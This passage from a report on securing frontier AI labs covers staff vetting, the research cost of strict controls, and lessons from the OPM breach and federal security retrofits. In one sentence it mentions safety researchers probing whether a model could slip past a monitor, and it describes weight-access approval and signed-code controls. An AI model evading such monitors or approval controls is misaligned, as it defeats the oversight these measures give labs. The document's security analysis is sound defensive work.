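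Export rules complicate this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The lab may need a separate license for each foreign employee and has to keep them away from the controlled work while it waits for approval. The government's policy is to deny licenses that would give Chinese nationals access to military technology. Just Security suggests excluding them only from narrow tasks, such as testing whether a model can help design certain weapons.

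The government could help with some of these problems. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Just Security proposes that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but employees would struggle to correct mistakes in files they couldn't see.

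The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the SL5 requirement, describes two ways to vet staff. A lab can use the government's own investigators, which gives the strongest assurance, or use the sensitivity levels without waiting for the government. The first option works poorly for foreign staff because they generally can't hold a US clearance. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what would count as an equivalent check for non-citizens.

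### Clearance times and continuous vetting

Government vetting is also slow. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average wait of nine to 12 months and states that an existing clearance may not shorten it. This average is longer than the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for a switch to SL5.

Even government agencies have to wait for new staff to be cleared. The US cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It is hard to tell whether waits are getting shorter. Federal auditors found that 63% of the official clearance statistics they examined were inaccurate or incomplete, and that an error in the processing times had lasted from 2020 to 2024 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly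 Wrong*).

AI may speed up vetting. The agency that runs most background checks says it is using AI to cut some work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described using AI for many very small decisions that then go to a human. AI should help more with searching records than with finding a former colleague and persuading him to talk.

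The government has also changed how it monitors people after they get a clearance. Investigators used to recheck people with top-secret access about every five years, so a new problem could go unnoticed for most of that time. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, computers continuously check criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something changes. This process, called continuous vetting, now covers millions of people.

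Continuous vetting alerts protect nothing until someone resolves them. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that defense contractors have complained about how little they know about DCSA's handling of alerts, and that DCSA is gathering more information. Continuous vetting also finds only what reaches a record, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, so it usually misses a private job offer from a foreign company.

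### Background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds and operates spacecraft for NASA. The California Institute of Technology runs it, so its scientists work for a contractor rather than the government. For decades they didn't need the standard federal background check. A 2004 presidential directive on identity cards led the government to extend the check to contractors with long-term access to federal sites. NASA added the requirement to the JPL contract in January 2007, and employees had until that October to complete the check or lose their access and their jobs.

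The check was milder than a typical clearance investigation. Employees had to say whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, whether they had received treatment or counseling. The government also used a form to ask their references about anything that might cast doubt on the employees' honesty or trustworthiness.

Twenty-eight employees, some of whom had worked at the laboratory for decades, sued in August 2007. They argued that the drug treatment question and the open-ended questions to references violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. An appeals court blocked the checks on them while the case continued.

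In January 2011, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *NASA v. Nelson* without dissent. Six justices assumed, without deciding, that there is a constitutional right to informational privacy. They held that the background-check questions were reasonable for an employer to ask, that the government had long asked its own staff similar things, and that the law protected the answers from public disclosure. They saw no reason to treat contractors differently, since their work was as important as that of civil servants. The remaining two justices agreed with the result but thought the Constitution contained no such right.

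The government won, but settling whether it could ask these 28 people a few questions took more than three years. An AI lab would ask its staff far more. The federal Constitution doesn't restrict private companies in this way, but the privacy right in California's constitution does apply to private employers, so the lab's staff could bring a similar case. They would also have more bargaining power, because a leading AI researcher can often change employers within weeks, while an engineer who flies planetary probes has few other places to work.

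The JPL case also shows that refusing vetting is poor evidence of guilt. The employees there objected publicly and on principle, while a spy would be more likely to fill in the form without complaint.

### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, by contrast, already held clearances when the government added a polygraph test. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of passing nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. Congress and the Department of Energy responded to the wider spying scare with polygraph tests for employees in sensitive positions. Congress soon expanded the program so that it could cover about 20,000 people.

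A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Lee took one in December 1998. The department's examiners judged that he passed, but the FBI later decided that he failed.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the evidence. Its 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, found 57 studies good enough to use. Most questioned people about a specific event, such as a mock theft. In those conditions the polygraph distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder, because the examiner asks about a whole career without knowing whether anything happened.

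The report worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test somewhat more accurate than was typical in the studies.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the polygraph's strict setting, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting, far fewer innocent people fail, but most of the spies pass. The council concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It accepted that the test might deter some people or prompt confessions, but the evidence for this was weak, and neither effect shows that the test can detect lies.

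The report also warned that laboratories could lose skilled people, either because a false result cast suspicion on them or because they left to avoid the test. Scientists at the laboratories had made the same objection from the start. Such losses are plausible, but the council didn't count how many people had left.

In 2003 the department first proposed keeping the program unchanged, then said later that year that it would cut the number of people covered to about 4,500. In 2006 it replaced most routine screening with tests given for specific reasons and some random tests. The program had therefore run for several years before the department adjusted it to the evidence.

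An AI lab couldn't copy the program on its own, because federal law has barred most private employers from routine polygraph screening since 1988. But the same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare, including software that scores employees' behavior for risk. Suppose wrongly removing a researcher costs a lab $5 million. With 1,598 false accusations for every eight spies, removing everyone who fails pays only if each spy would otherwise do about $1 billion of harm. A lab could justify a much weaker test if it responded to a failed test with a conversation or a temporary limit on access.

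### What vetting would have caught at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centers. He copied text into the notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

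A check when he was hired would probably have found nothing, since the alleged copying began three years later. This supports vetting people again after they join. Vetting staff every 13 months would have had about an 87% chance of reaching him during the alleged copying, but the check might still have missed the signs. In June 2022, a Chinese start-up emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, but an ordinary background check doesn't include private email. He was also in China from late October 2022 until March 2023, but a private investigator can't search border records.

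By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company in China and was its chief executive. A search of business records might have revealed this about seven months before Google learned of it, though he had already taken the 1,000 files. Google's employment agreement barred outside work that conflicted with its business, but he told Google about neither role. A rule like the one at SenL-3 would have added little if it relied on him to report his own outside work.

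A lab might also have overlooked him because of his rank. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), but his job gave him access to designs that competitors would value. Assigning levels by access would work better than by seniority. But the SL5 levels depend mainly on access to models and critical infrastructure, so someone who had access only to design documents might still be assigned one of the lowest levels.

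Checks for links to a foreign government might also have cleared Ding. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, only that Ding had come to want to make money from it (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

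Ding's theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and is appealing (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A sentence that short may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company.

### Limiting access and watching actions instead

Some security specialists would put most of the effort into limiting what employees can access. Vetting tries to predict who will betray the lab, whereas access limits also help when someone steals an honest employee's password or threatens their family. The limits apply to everyone, so they raise fewer questions about nationality. They also reduce what people can give away by accident. The experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class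 of attacker, and the report lists casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which divides knowledge so that few people have all of it.

Google already did much of this. It gave access to the files only to staff whose work involved them, logged transfers, and restricted network access for employees traveling to China. But Ding needed many of the files for his job. In December 2023 Google noticed a new upload and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google didn't search his earlier activity until three weeks later, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then found the 1,000 files in logs it already had. A rule that any suspicious upload triggers a search of the person's full history would probably have exposed him sooner than any background check.

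Limits on access also depend on people, who set the permissions, read the logs and approve requests. While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office on three days to make it look as if he was there. The colleague may have thought it a harmless favor, but a spy could ask a colleague to approve an access request in the same way.

Vetting strengthens the rule that two people must approve access to weights. If a share f of the approvers are disloyal and the lab picks two at random, the chance that both are disloyal is about f². If f is 1%, that chance is one in 10,000, and if vetting halves f, it falls to one in 40,000. The benefit shrinks if a spy can choose a friend as the second person, so the lab should assign approvers itself.

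Monitoring also cannot detect some leaks, because a researcher can describe a training method over dinner without touching a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include government-standard vetting at their highest levels of protection, along with limits on researchers' travel and communication.

A lab can make vetting easier by first withdrawing access to the model weights from researchers who don't need it. If a thorough investigation takes 60 hours per person, vetting 2,000 researchers would take 120,000 hours, or about 65 years of one person's work. If only 50 people needed access, vetting them would take 3,000 hours, which two investigators could finish in less than a year.

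The lab could also ask for volunteers when it opens a new isolated environment. Employees who wanted to work there would apply knowing the terms, much as outside candidates do, and those who objected could keep their current jobs. This would avoid some of the kind of conflict that occurred at JPL. It would do less to protect research secrets, because employees who declined would still know the methods they helped develop.

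## How much strict security slows research

Researchers who volunteered to work in an isolated environment would want to know how much less they would get done there. No AI lab has published a measurement, and informed guesses differ widely.

### What people expect

Some AI safety researchers expect strict security to slow research a lot, mostly because offices would have no internet access and a second person would have to inspect all the code and commands for any unusual work with the weights. Researchers would also have to wait for permission to use new tools, or for someone to unlock an account after a false alarm. These safety researchers are not very worried about guards and locked doors.

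Strict security could slow safety research even more than work on making models stronger. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts how a very capable model will behave, so safety researchers mostly experiment on the strongest model they can get. They might retrain it in a new way and see how it responds, or look for ways it could slip past a monitor. These experiments require wide access to the strongest model, which is the one a secure lab would share least.

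Google also expects strict security to slow innovation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a RAND security level for each of several dangerous abilities. For a model that substantially speeds up AI development, Google recommends SL3. It expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and tools, which makes the weights alone less valuable to a thief, and it gives this as a reason against any level with "substantial innovation costs". Google accepts slower innovation and recommends SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

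Google recommends a security level between SL2 and SL3 for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, although it says states might want to steal them. It thinks automated defenses could limit the harm, so stricter security probably isn't worth slowing innovation. Google doesn't estimate how large that slowdown would be. If SL4 turned out to slow research by only a few percent, Google's argument for the lower levels would be much weaker.

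Other people think good tools can keep most controls from slowing research much. Thiergart and colleagues are closer to this view, since they want to keep innovation fast and see clear opportunities to adapt strict measures to how AI labs work. Their signed-code rule covers only work that touches the protected weights directly, so a safety researcher who just asks the model questions would lose little time. But researchers who retrain the model or study its internal workings would have to wait, which would slow a good deal of safety research.

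### One-time and lasting costs

Strict security can slow research in three ways. The lab loses time while it adopts the new measures, each experiment may take longer afterwards, and researchers learn less from each other.

The changeover is the easiest to notice. Anthropic hasn't said how much research it lost during its hardening effort in the spring of 2026, when it also paused most new product features. Suppose a lab loses D weeks of research during the changeover and then works more slowly by a fraction s. Over N weeks, it loses

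D + s × (N − D)

weeks of research. If D is eight weeks and s is 10%, the lab loses about 18 weeks over two years. If s is 40%, it loses about 46. The lasting slowdown overtakes the disruption 80 weeks after the changeover in the first case, but only 20 weeks after it in the second. A lab that expects the next two years to be decisive should therefore worry more about s unless it is confident that s is small.

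### Waiting for approval

The lasting slowdown depends heavily on how long a typical experiment takes. If a researcher works H hours a week, each experiment takes c hours from first idea to result, and approval adds w hours, she can complete

H ÷ (c + w)

experiments a week, one after another. The table assumes a 40-hour week.

| Wait for approval | Half-hour test | Five-hour experiment | 40-hour experiment |
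|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 53 | 7.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 hours | 11 | 5 | 0.93 |
| One working day | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.83 |

If a researcher must wait three hours for a colleague to approve her code before each experiment, she completes 7% fewer long experiments but 86% fewer quick tests. This supports the pessimists' concern about safety research, because someone looking for odd behavior in a new model may try dozens of small changes a day. The optimists put so much faith in tools because they can shorten the wait. For a five-hour experiment, a three-hour wait reduces her output by 38%, while a 15-minute automated review reduces it by only 5%. The lab would have to trust the automated reviewer to catch code written by a skilled spy.

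She can make up for some of the wait by running experiments in parallel. If each five-hour experiment needs two hours of her attention, she can finish at most 20 a week. With four under way at once, she could reach that limit even with a three-hour wait. This doesn't help when she needs one result before she can design the next experiment.

Waiting for approval slows AI agents much more than human researchers. An agent that works around the clock and finishes an experiment every ten minutes could run about 1,000 a week. If it had to wait 15 minutes for approval before each one, it would run about 400, and with a three-hour wait it would run 53. A lab that hopes to automate its research therefore can't have a person approve every experiment.

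### Losing informal exchange

Researchers often learn useful things by accident. Someone mentions at lunch that a method failed, and a colleague on another team drops her plan to try it. If 200 researchers can talk freely, 19,900 pairs might have such a conversation. If the lab divides them into ten groups of 20 and forbids them to discuss their work outside their own group, only 1,900 pairs remain.

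Most of the lost pairs would never have told each other anything important, so this doesn't mean research falls by 90%. But the damage is hard to see, because a researcher who repeats someone else's failed experiment doesn't know she is repeating it, and neither does her manager. A lab could reduce the loss by having a few people read every group's results and pass on what others need, though those people would then know most of its secrets.

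### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all its work over safety and security. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later tried to estimate the cost. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), on 7 July staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. The director suspended operations on 16 July, citing a year of similar incidents.

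Investigators found that the disks had never existed. Somebody had entered inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Because the laboratory couldn't trust its own records, it had to treat a clerical error as a possible theft.

Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the safest first. Some critical work continued throughout under special supervision.

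| Risk | Activities | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | All by 18 August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | All by 16 December 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | 78% by 3 February 2005 |

The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, after more than ten months. By then staff had found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. They had also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries run by security specialists.

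The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, about 6% of its annual operating costs of roughly $2 billion. The agency that oversees it gave an upper limit of $370 million, or about 18%. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, mainly because the laboratory hadn't recorded how employees spent their time. Instead, the laboratory had asked managers to estimate how much of their staff's work fell into each risk group. The agency couldn't check those estimates, so it counted each unit as fully stopped until the unit's last activity restarted.

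GAO gives the example of a unit with $10,000 a day in labor costs, where a tenth of the work is high-risk. When only the high-risk work is still shut down, the laboratory counts $1,000 a day and the agency counts the full $10,000. The laboratory also left out many support costs, which would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. Neither figure includes the later cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems.

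Managers at the laboratory and the agency said that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. They had moved some tests to other laboratories, put urgent work first and asked some staff to work overtime. They also dropped less important tests and left scientists less time to analyze results. Only one major delivery date in the weapons program changed, with a repaired X-ray facility delayed by six months.

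This is fairly encouraging about the one-time disruption, even for a stoppage much longer than most AI labs would consider. But missed deadlines are a poor measure of lost research. GAO found little effect on the laboratory's general science, partly because individual scientists ran many of those programs without critical deadlines. Such scientists can lose two months of work without missing a deadline, and much AI research is done the same way. The lasting delay per experiment is also hard to estimate from this case, since Los Alamos had already worked under strict rules for decades.

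### Rules that people work around

A lab can also underestimate how much a rule slows research when its staff have stopped following it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They found that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and comply only up to a point. The "budget" is the amount of trouble a person will accept.

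Suppose a researcher will tolerate an hour of security chores a week, and her lab has ten rules that each take ten minutes a week. She will skip four of them, probably the most annoying ones rather than the least important. Beautement and colleagues therefore suggest saving people's limited patience for the rules where compliance matters most. An AI lab might drop frequent password changes so that researchers have more patience for the approval rule on weights.

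People who skip a security rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*. All of them understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When an official rule seemed to make their work impossible, some invented a substitute, usually without the security team's knowledge. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did.

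Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that punishment or training will get employees to follow burdensome security rules. A company can't discipline most of its staff, and people who already find the rules burdensome see training as more wasted time. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, also reports a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Rules that took almost no effort worked better. One employee said people in a new wing couldn't leave papers out because they had no assigned desks and might sit somewhere else the next day.

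AI labs could easily run into the same problem. Anthropic suspended two models in June over export rules for foreign staff and users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that blunt restrictions can fracture teams and push workarounds into less transparent channels. A researcher who can't get data out of a secure network might rebuild part of the experiment on an ordinary one. This would slow her work only a little, but the lab would lose much of the protection the secure network was meant to provide.

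### Why early habits last

A lab's first employees set habits that later ones copy. If senior researchers talk about unreleased models at parties, a newcomer will conclude that this is normal, even if the rules forbid it. A lab known for openness also attracts people who like to work openly, and it tends to promote those who get results quickly. By the time its leaders want stricter security, many of the managers who would have to enforce it have advanced by avoiding delays.

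Los Alamos had this difficulty even though its work was secret. A 2001 report to its management found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental rules as an obstacle to their science. Scientists there were also objecting to polygraph tests. In 2005 the federal official who oversaw the site still described a culture of noncompliance. That June, after the stand-down ended, an employee inhaled acid fumes, went to the hospital and didn't report the accident to management for seven weeks.

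Ten months of disruption evidently did not change how everyone at Los Alamos worked. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). GAO also found that the laboratory's annual performance plans did too little to reward long-term improvements in security.

Rapid growth gives AI labs one advantage. If a lab doubles its staff every year, three-quarters of its employees will have joined under the new rules two years after they begin. These newer employees could see strict security as normal if the colleagues who train them do. In the interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues, 20 people said their coworkers' behavior made them more careful. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked.

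### A measurement that would settle it

A lab could measure the slowdown by moving research teams into a strict environment at different times, in random order. It would give each team a few weeks to learn the tools, then compare the teams that had moved with those still waiting. Counting experiments isn't enough, because people might run more trivial ones, so reviewers who didn't know which teams had moved could also judge the quality of the results.

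The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose teams' output varies by about 30% for ordinary reasons, and the lab compares 20 teams in each group. The standard error of the difference would be 30% × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 9.5 percentage points. The trial could then distinguish a 40% slowdown from a 10% one, but not a 10% slowdown from none.

The lab should record how long each approval takes, which experiments people abandon, and how often they ask for exceptions. It should start on the first day, since Los Alamos never managed to work out afterwards how much security had slowed its research. It should also ask staff about workarounds and promise not to punish them for honest answers. Otherwise a control might seem to cause little delay only because nobody follows it.

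A lab should keep its results for safety research separate from those for other work. If teams that retrain models or study their internal workings lost 40% of their output while the rest lost 5%, a lab that looked only at the average would miss the damage that worries the pessimists most. With separate results, it could give those teams the fastest reviewers and more machines inside the enclave.

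## What US federal modernization since the OPM breach shows

AI labs have published very little about how long it takes to secure an organization while it keeps working. US government agencies have a much longer public record, because independent auditors check their security every year. Since 2015, agencies have made large gains on one security measure within a month but left others unfinished for more than a decade.

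### What the intruders took

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles human resources for the federal government. At the time of the breach, it also ran most background investigations for security clearances, so its files held what applicants had disclosed about drug use, money trouble and mental health treatment. In mid-2015 OPM announced that intruders had copied these files. Most observers attribute the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government.

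| Records | People affected | When the intruder took them |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation files | 21.5 million | July and August 2014 |
| Personnel records | 4.2 million | December 2014 |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million of the 21.5 million | From 26 March 2015 |

About 1.8 million of the 21.5 million people affected were non-applicants, mostly applicants' spouses and partners, according to OPM's breakdown in HSDL's *OPM Data Breach*. OPM also took months to find out how much data it had lost. It first counted 1.1 million sets of fingerprints. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised that figure in September 2015, after analysts found archived records that nobody had examined.

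KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site, gives a timeline from the congressional investigation. On 20 March 2014 a government response team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months to learn what he wanted, then expelled him on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang". This fast, concentrated effort removed only the intruder OPM knew about. A second intruder had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, and OPM didn't find the first sign of him until 15 April 2015, more than 11 months later.

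### Eight years of warnings

OPM's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, had warned about the weaknesses since fiscal 2007, when OPM lacked basic security policies, according to *OPM*, the head of audits' testimony to Congress (Esser, 2015). Each office ran its own systems, and the person responsible for a system's security often had another full-time job and no background in security.

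The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* came out in November 2014, while the second intruder was still inside. It found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorization, the formal security assessment that every federal system needs before it may operate. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations.

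The auditors had recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down systems without an authorization, but she shut down none. Esser thought one of the main reasons systems lacked authorizations was that their owners faced no consequences. The inspector general's office co-owned one of these systems.

OPM also had no accurate central list of its servers and databases. It had good scanning tools, but some scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and it never scanned some servers. OPM therefore didn't know how much security debt it had, even after eight years of audits.

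The most useful detail for an AI lab is OPM's incomplete use of smart cards. Federal employees carry an identity card with a chip, and a thief who has only a password can't log in to a system that requires the card. The budget office had told agencies to require it on all systems by the start of fiscal 2012. By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required the card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications required it.

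Workstations share one central login, so engineers can change the rule once for everyone, but each application may have its own login, written at a different time by different people. If OPM had two teams and each needed three months to convert an application, converting all 47 would take almost six years.

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a House Oversight Committee report, concludes that the breach was preventable. It argues that a second login factor for remote users would have cut off the intruder's access. OPM adopted one in early 2015, months after the background files were stolen. The check would have worked best before May 2014, when the intruder installed a backdoor, because an intruder with a backdoor may no longer need to log in.

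The committee's staff called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*. The report came from the Republican majority, and *The final word on the OPM breach?* (Robinson, 2016) notes that the committee's Democrats rejected parts of it. The verdict fits the missing authorizations and inventory, which needed no new technology, better than it fits the old applications.

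### Thirty days to require a smart card

In June 2015 Tony Scott, the US government's chief information officer, ordered a 30-day Cybersecurity Sprint. Agencies had to fix critical flaws, cut the number of users with powerful accounts, and require many more people to log in with a government smart card or an equally strong method. Scott reported the results in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*.

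| Users in civilian agencies | Strong login before | Strong login after |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 42% | 72% |
| Users with powerful accounts | 33% | Nearly 75% |

Federal News Network's *The impact of two-factor authentication on security* (2015) reports increases of 65% to 78% at the Labor Department, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Still, Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reports that only 14 of 24 agencies reached the sprint's login target. The "before" figures come from the last quarterly report, so agencies may have made some of the gains before the sprint began.

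This measure moved quickly mainly because agencies had already spent about a decade issuing the cards and installing readers. The cards were created by the same 2004 presidential directive that led to the dispute over background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In many places, the sprint only had to make using the cards mandatory instead of optional. Scott could also measure the result with one number, which agencies had been publishing every quarter since 2011. An agency head who fell behind would look bad within weeks.

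The sprint is therefore good evidence that leaders can quickly put a prepared measure into force. It also supports the case for labs to plan years ahead, because nobody could have designed, issued and connected millions of cards in 30 days.

The remaining gap also mattered more than one would expect from the percentages. Suppose a thief has the passwords of ten randomly chosen users. If 42% of users need a card to log in, the thief almost certainly has at least one password that works without a card. At 72%, the chance is still 96%. At 95%, roughly the level 13 of the largest agencies reached for their powerful accounts, it falls to 40%.

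Agencies were still working on login security eight years after the OPM breach. In July 2023 the White House brought officials and companies together to discuss wider use of phishing-resistant login methods, which prevent a fake website from capturing a login and reusing it (White House, 2023).

### The new environment that OPM didn't finish

OPM also tried building a new environment and moving into it. After the first intrusion, it planned to replace its scattered infrastructure with two modern data centers, a project it called the Shell. House Oversight Committee investigators date the project's contract with Imperatis to June 2014. OPM awarded the contract without competition, according to FCW's *Official documents, interviews reveal scope of OPM’s financial woes* (2015). The plan had four phases: secure the existing systems, build the Shell, move everything into it, and retire the old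 equipment.

The inspector general generally agreed with the strategy but objected to the planning. In June 2015 he sent the director an urgent warning about it, *Flash Audit Alert* (McFarland, 2015). Many critical applications, including those that paid federal retirees and managed background investigations, ran on old mainframes. According to PBS's *Government audit raises serious concerns*, he wrote that programmers would have to completely renovate these applications before they could run in the Shell. A much smaller migration, of a single system, had taken two years and cost $30 million.

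The plan then made security on the old network worse. OPM put off renewing security authorizations until it had moved the applications, and FEDweek reports that the inspector general called this decision "extremely poor". OPM's reluctance to assess systems it was about to replace was understandable, but the move kept getting delayed. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization in fiscal 2015, compared with 11 the year before.

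By May 2016, the main contractor had left and OPM still hadn't done most of the planning that federal rules required (Nextgov, *IG*, 2016). After this first attempt failed, OPM submitted a new plan in December 2017, but the inspector general found that it left out the total cost (FedScoop, *OIG pans OPM’s most recent IT modernization plan*).

An AI lab that builds an isolated environment could easily repeat the mistake. Engineers will see little point in repairing a network they expect to leave, so the lab should decide which repairs continue until the move is complete. OPM's project was also much larger than an isolated environment for model weights. OPM tried to move every application, including the hardest ones to move, while a lab could start with one model and the few programs it needs.

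OPM ran its own sprint in fiscal 2016 to catch up on authorizations. FedScoop's *Audit* reports that the sprint helped, though the inspector general still found a serious weakness. Assessors lacked enough accurate information to judge the risks, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017). Speed did more harm here than in the smart card sprint because a rushed assessor can give full approval to a system he barely understands, while a system either requires a card or doesn't.

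Some of the gains didn't last. OPM had five chief information officers in three years and lost many of its technical staff, and MeriTalk reports that the agency began failing requirements it had previously met.

### Zero trust by the end of fiscal 2024

In 2020 Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds's network management software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. It gave agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust, and 180 days to adopt multi-factor login and encrypt their data.

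The White House budget office turned the order into specific goals in a January 2022 memorandum, M-22-09. By the end of September 2024, agencies had to list all their devices, encrypt traffic inside their networks, test applications as though anyone on the internet could reach them, and give staff phishing-resistant logins. The memorandum also required agencies to check users not only at the edge of the network but at each application, which OPM's 47 applications had not done.

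The central agencies quickly finished most of their own tasks. In April 2024 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that they had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements, such as issuing guidance and definitions. That September the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the largest agencies had met more than 90% of their zero-trust goals.

Her figure came from the agencies and measures how many tasks they finished, not whether an intruder could still move around inside their networks. An agency that has listed 95% of its devices can count the goal as nearly complete, even though an attacker may prefer to target the 5% it hasn't listed. The tasks also ranged from naming a person in charge, which takes an afternoon, to changing the login of a 40-year-old application, which may take years.

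The Defense Department gave itself more time. In 2022 it defined 91 zero trust activities that each part of the department must complete by the end of fiscal 2027, which is still ten months away. The Navy reported in 2024 that it had already completed all 91 for Flank Speed, its cloud service for email and office software. Flank Speed is fairly new and built on a commercial cloud, so this suggests that zero trust is much easier to achieve in a new system. It is weak evidence of how fast the department can convert older weapons and logistics systems.

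### Ten critical legacy systems

In June 2019, GAO identified ten critical federal systems that most needed modernization, one of which belonged to OPM. The systems were about eight to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Some used programming languages that few people still know, and several had known security flaws. Three of the ten agencies had no documented plan to modernize their system, and only two had a complete one.

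By February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten. At that pace the other seven would take 13 more years, though several projects could finish close together. In July 2025 GAO published a new list of 11 systems in urgent need of work, seven of which had known vulnerabilities.

These systems are slow to replace because their programs contain decades of rules about taxes, benefits and payments, often with no other complete record of them. An agency can't stop paying people while programmers work out what the code does. It usually has to run the old and new systems side by side and compare their results, which costs more than running either one alone. AI agents could speed up translating the code, but an agency with an undocumented payment system would first have to write the kind of automated checks that the Bun rewrite relied on.

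### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

The largest of the government's retrofits is its current move to post-quantum encryption. Most encrypted connections begin with key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be recording. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, but a large quantum computer could. Most digital signatures rely on similar problems. Post-quantum encryption replaces both sets of methods with ones that should resist quantum computers.

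An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once he has such a computer. Suppose data must stay secret for x years and an organization needs y years to replace its encryption. It will have exposed some of its secrets if somebody breaks the old methods within

x + y

years. A clearance file may stay sensitive for 30 years. If replacement takes four and a half, the agency needs the old encryption to hold for 34.5 years. Model weights would probably be obsolete within two or three years, so a lab has less to fear from recordings of its traffic. It has more to fear from forged signatures. In the SL5 design, a weight enclave runs any program that carries a valid signature.

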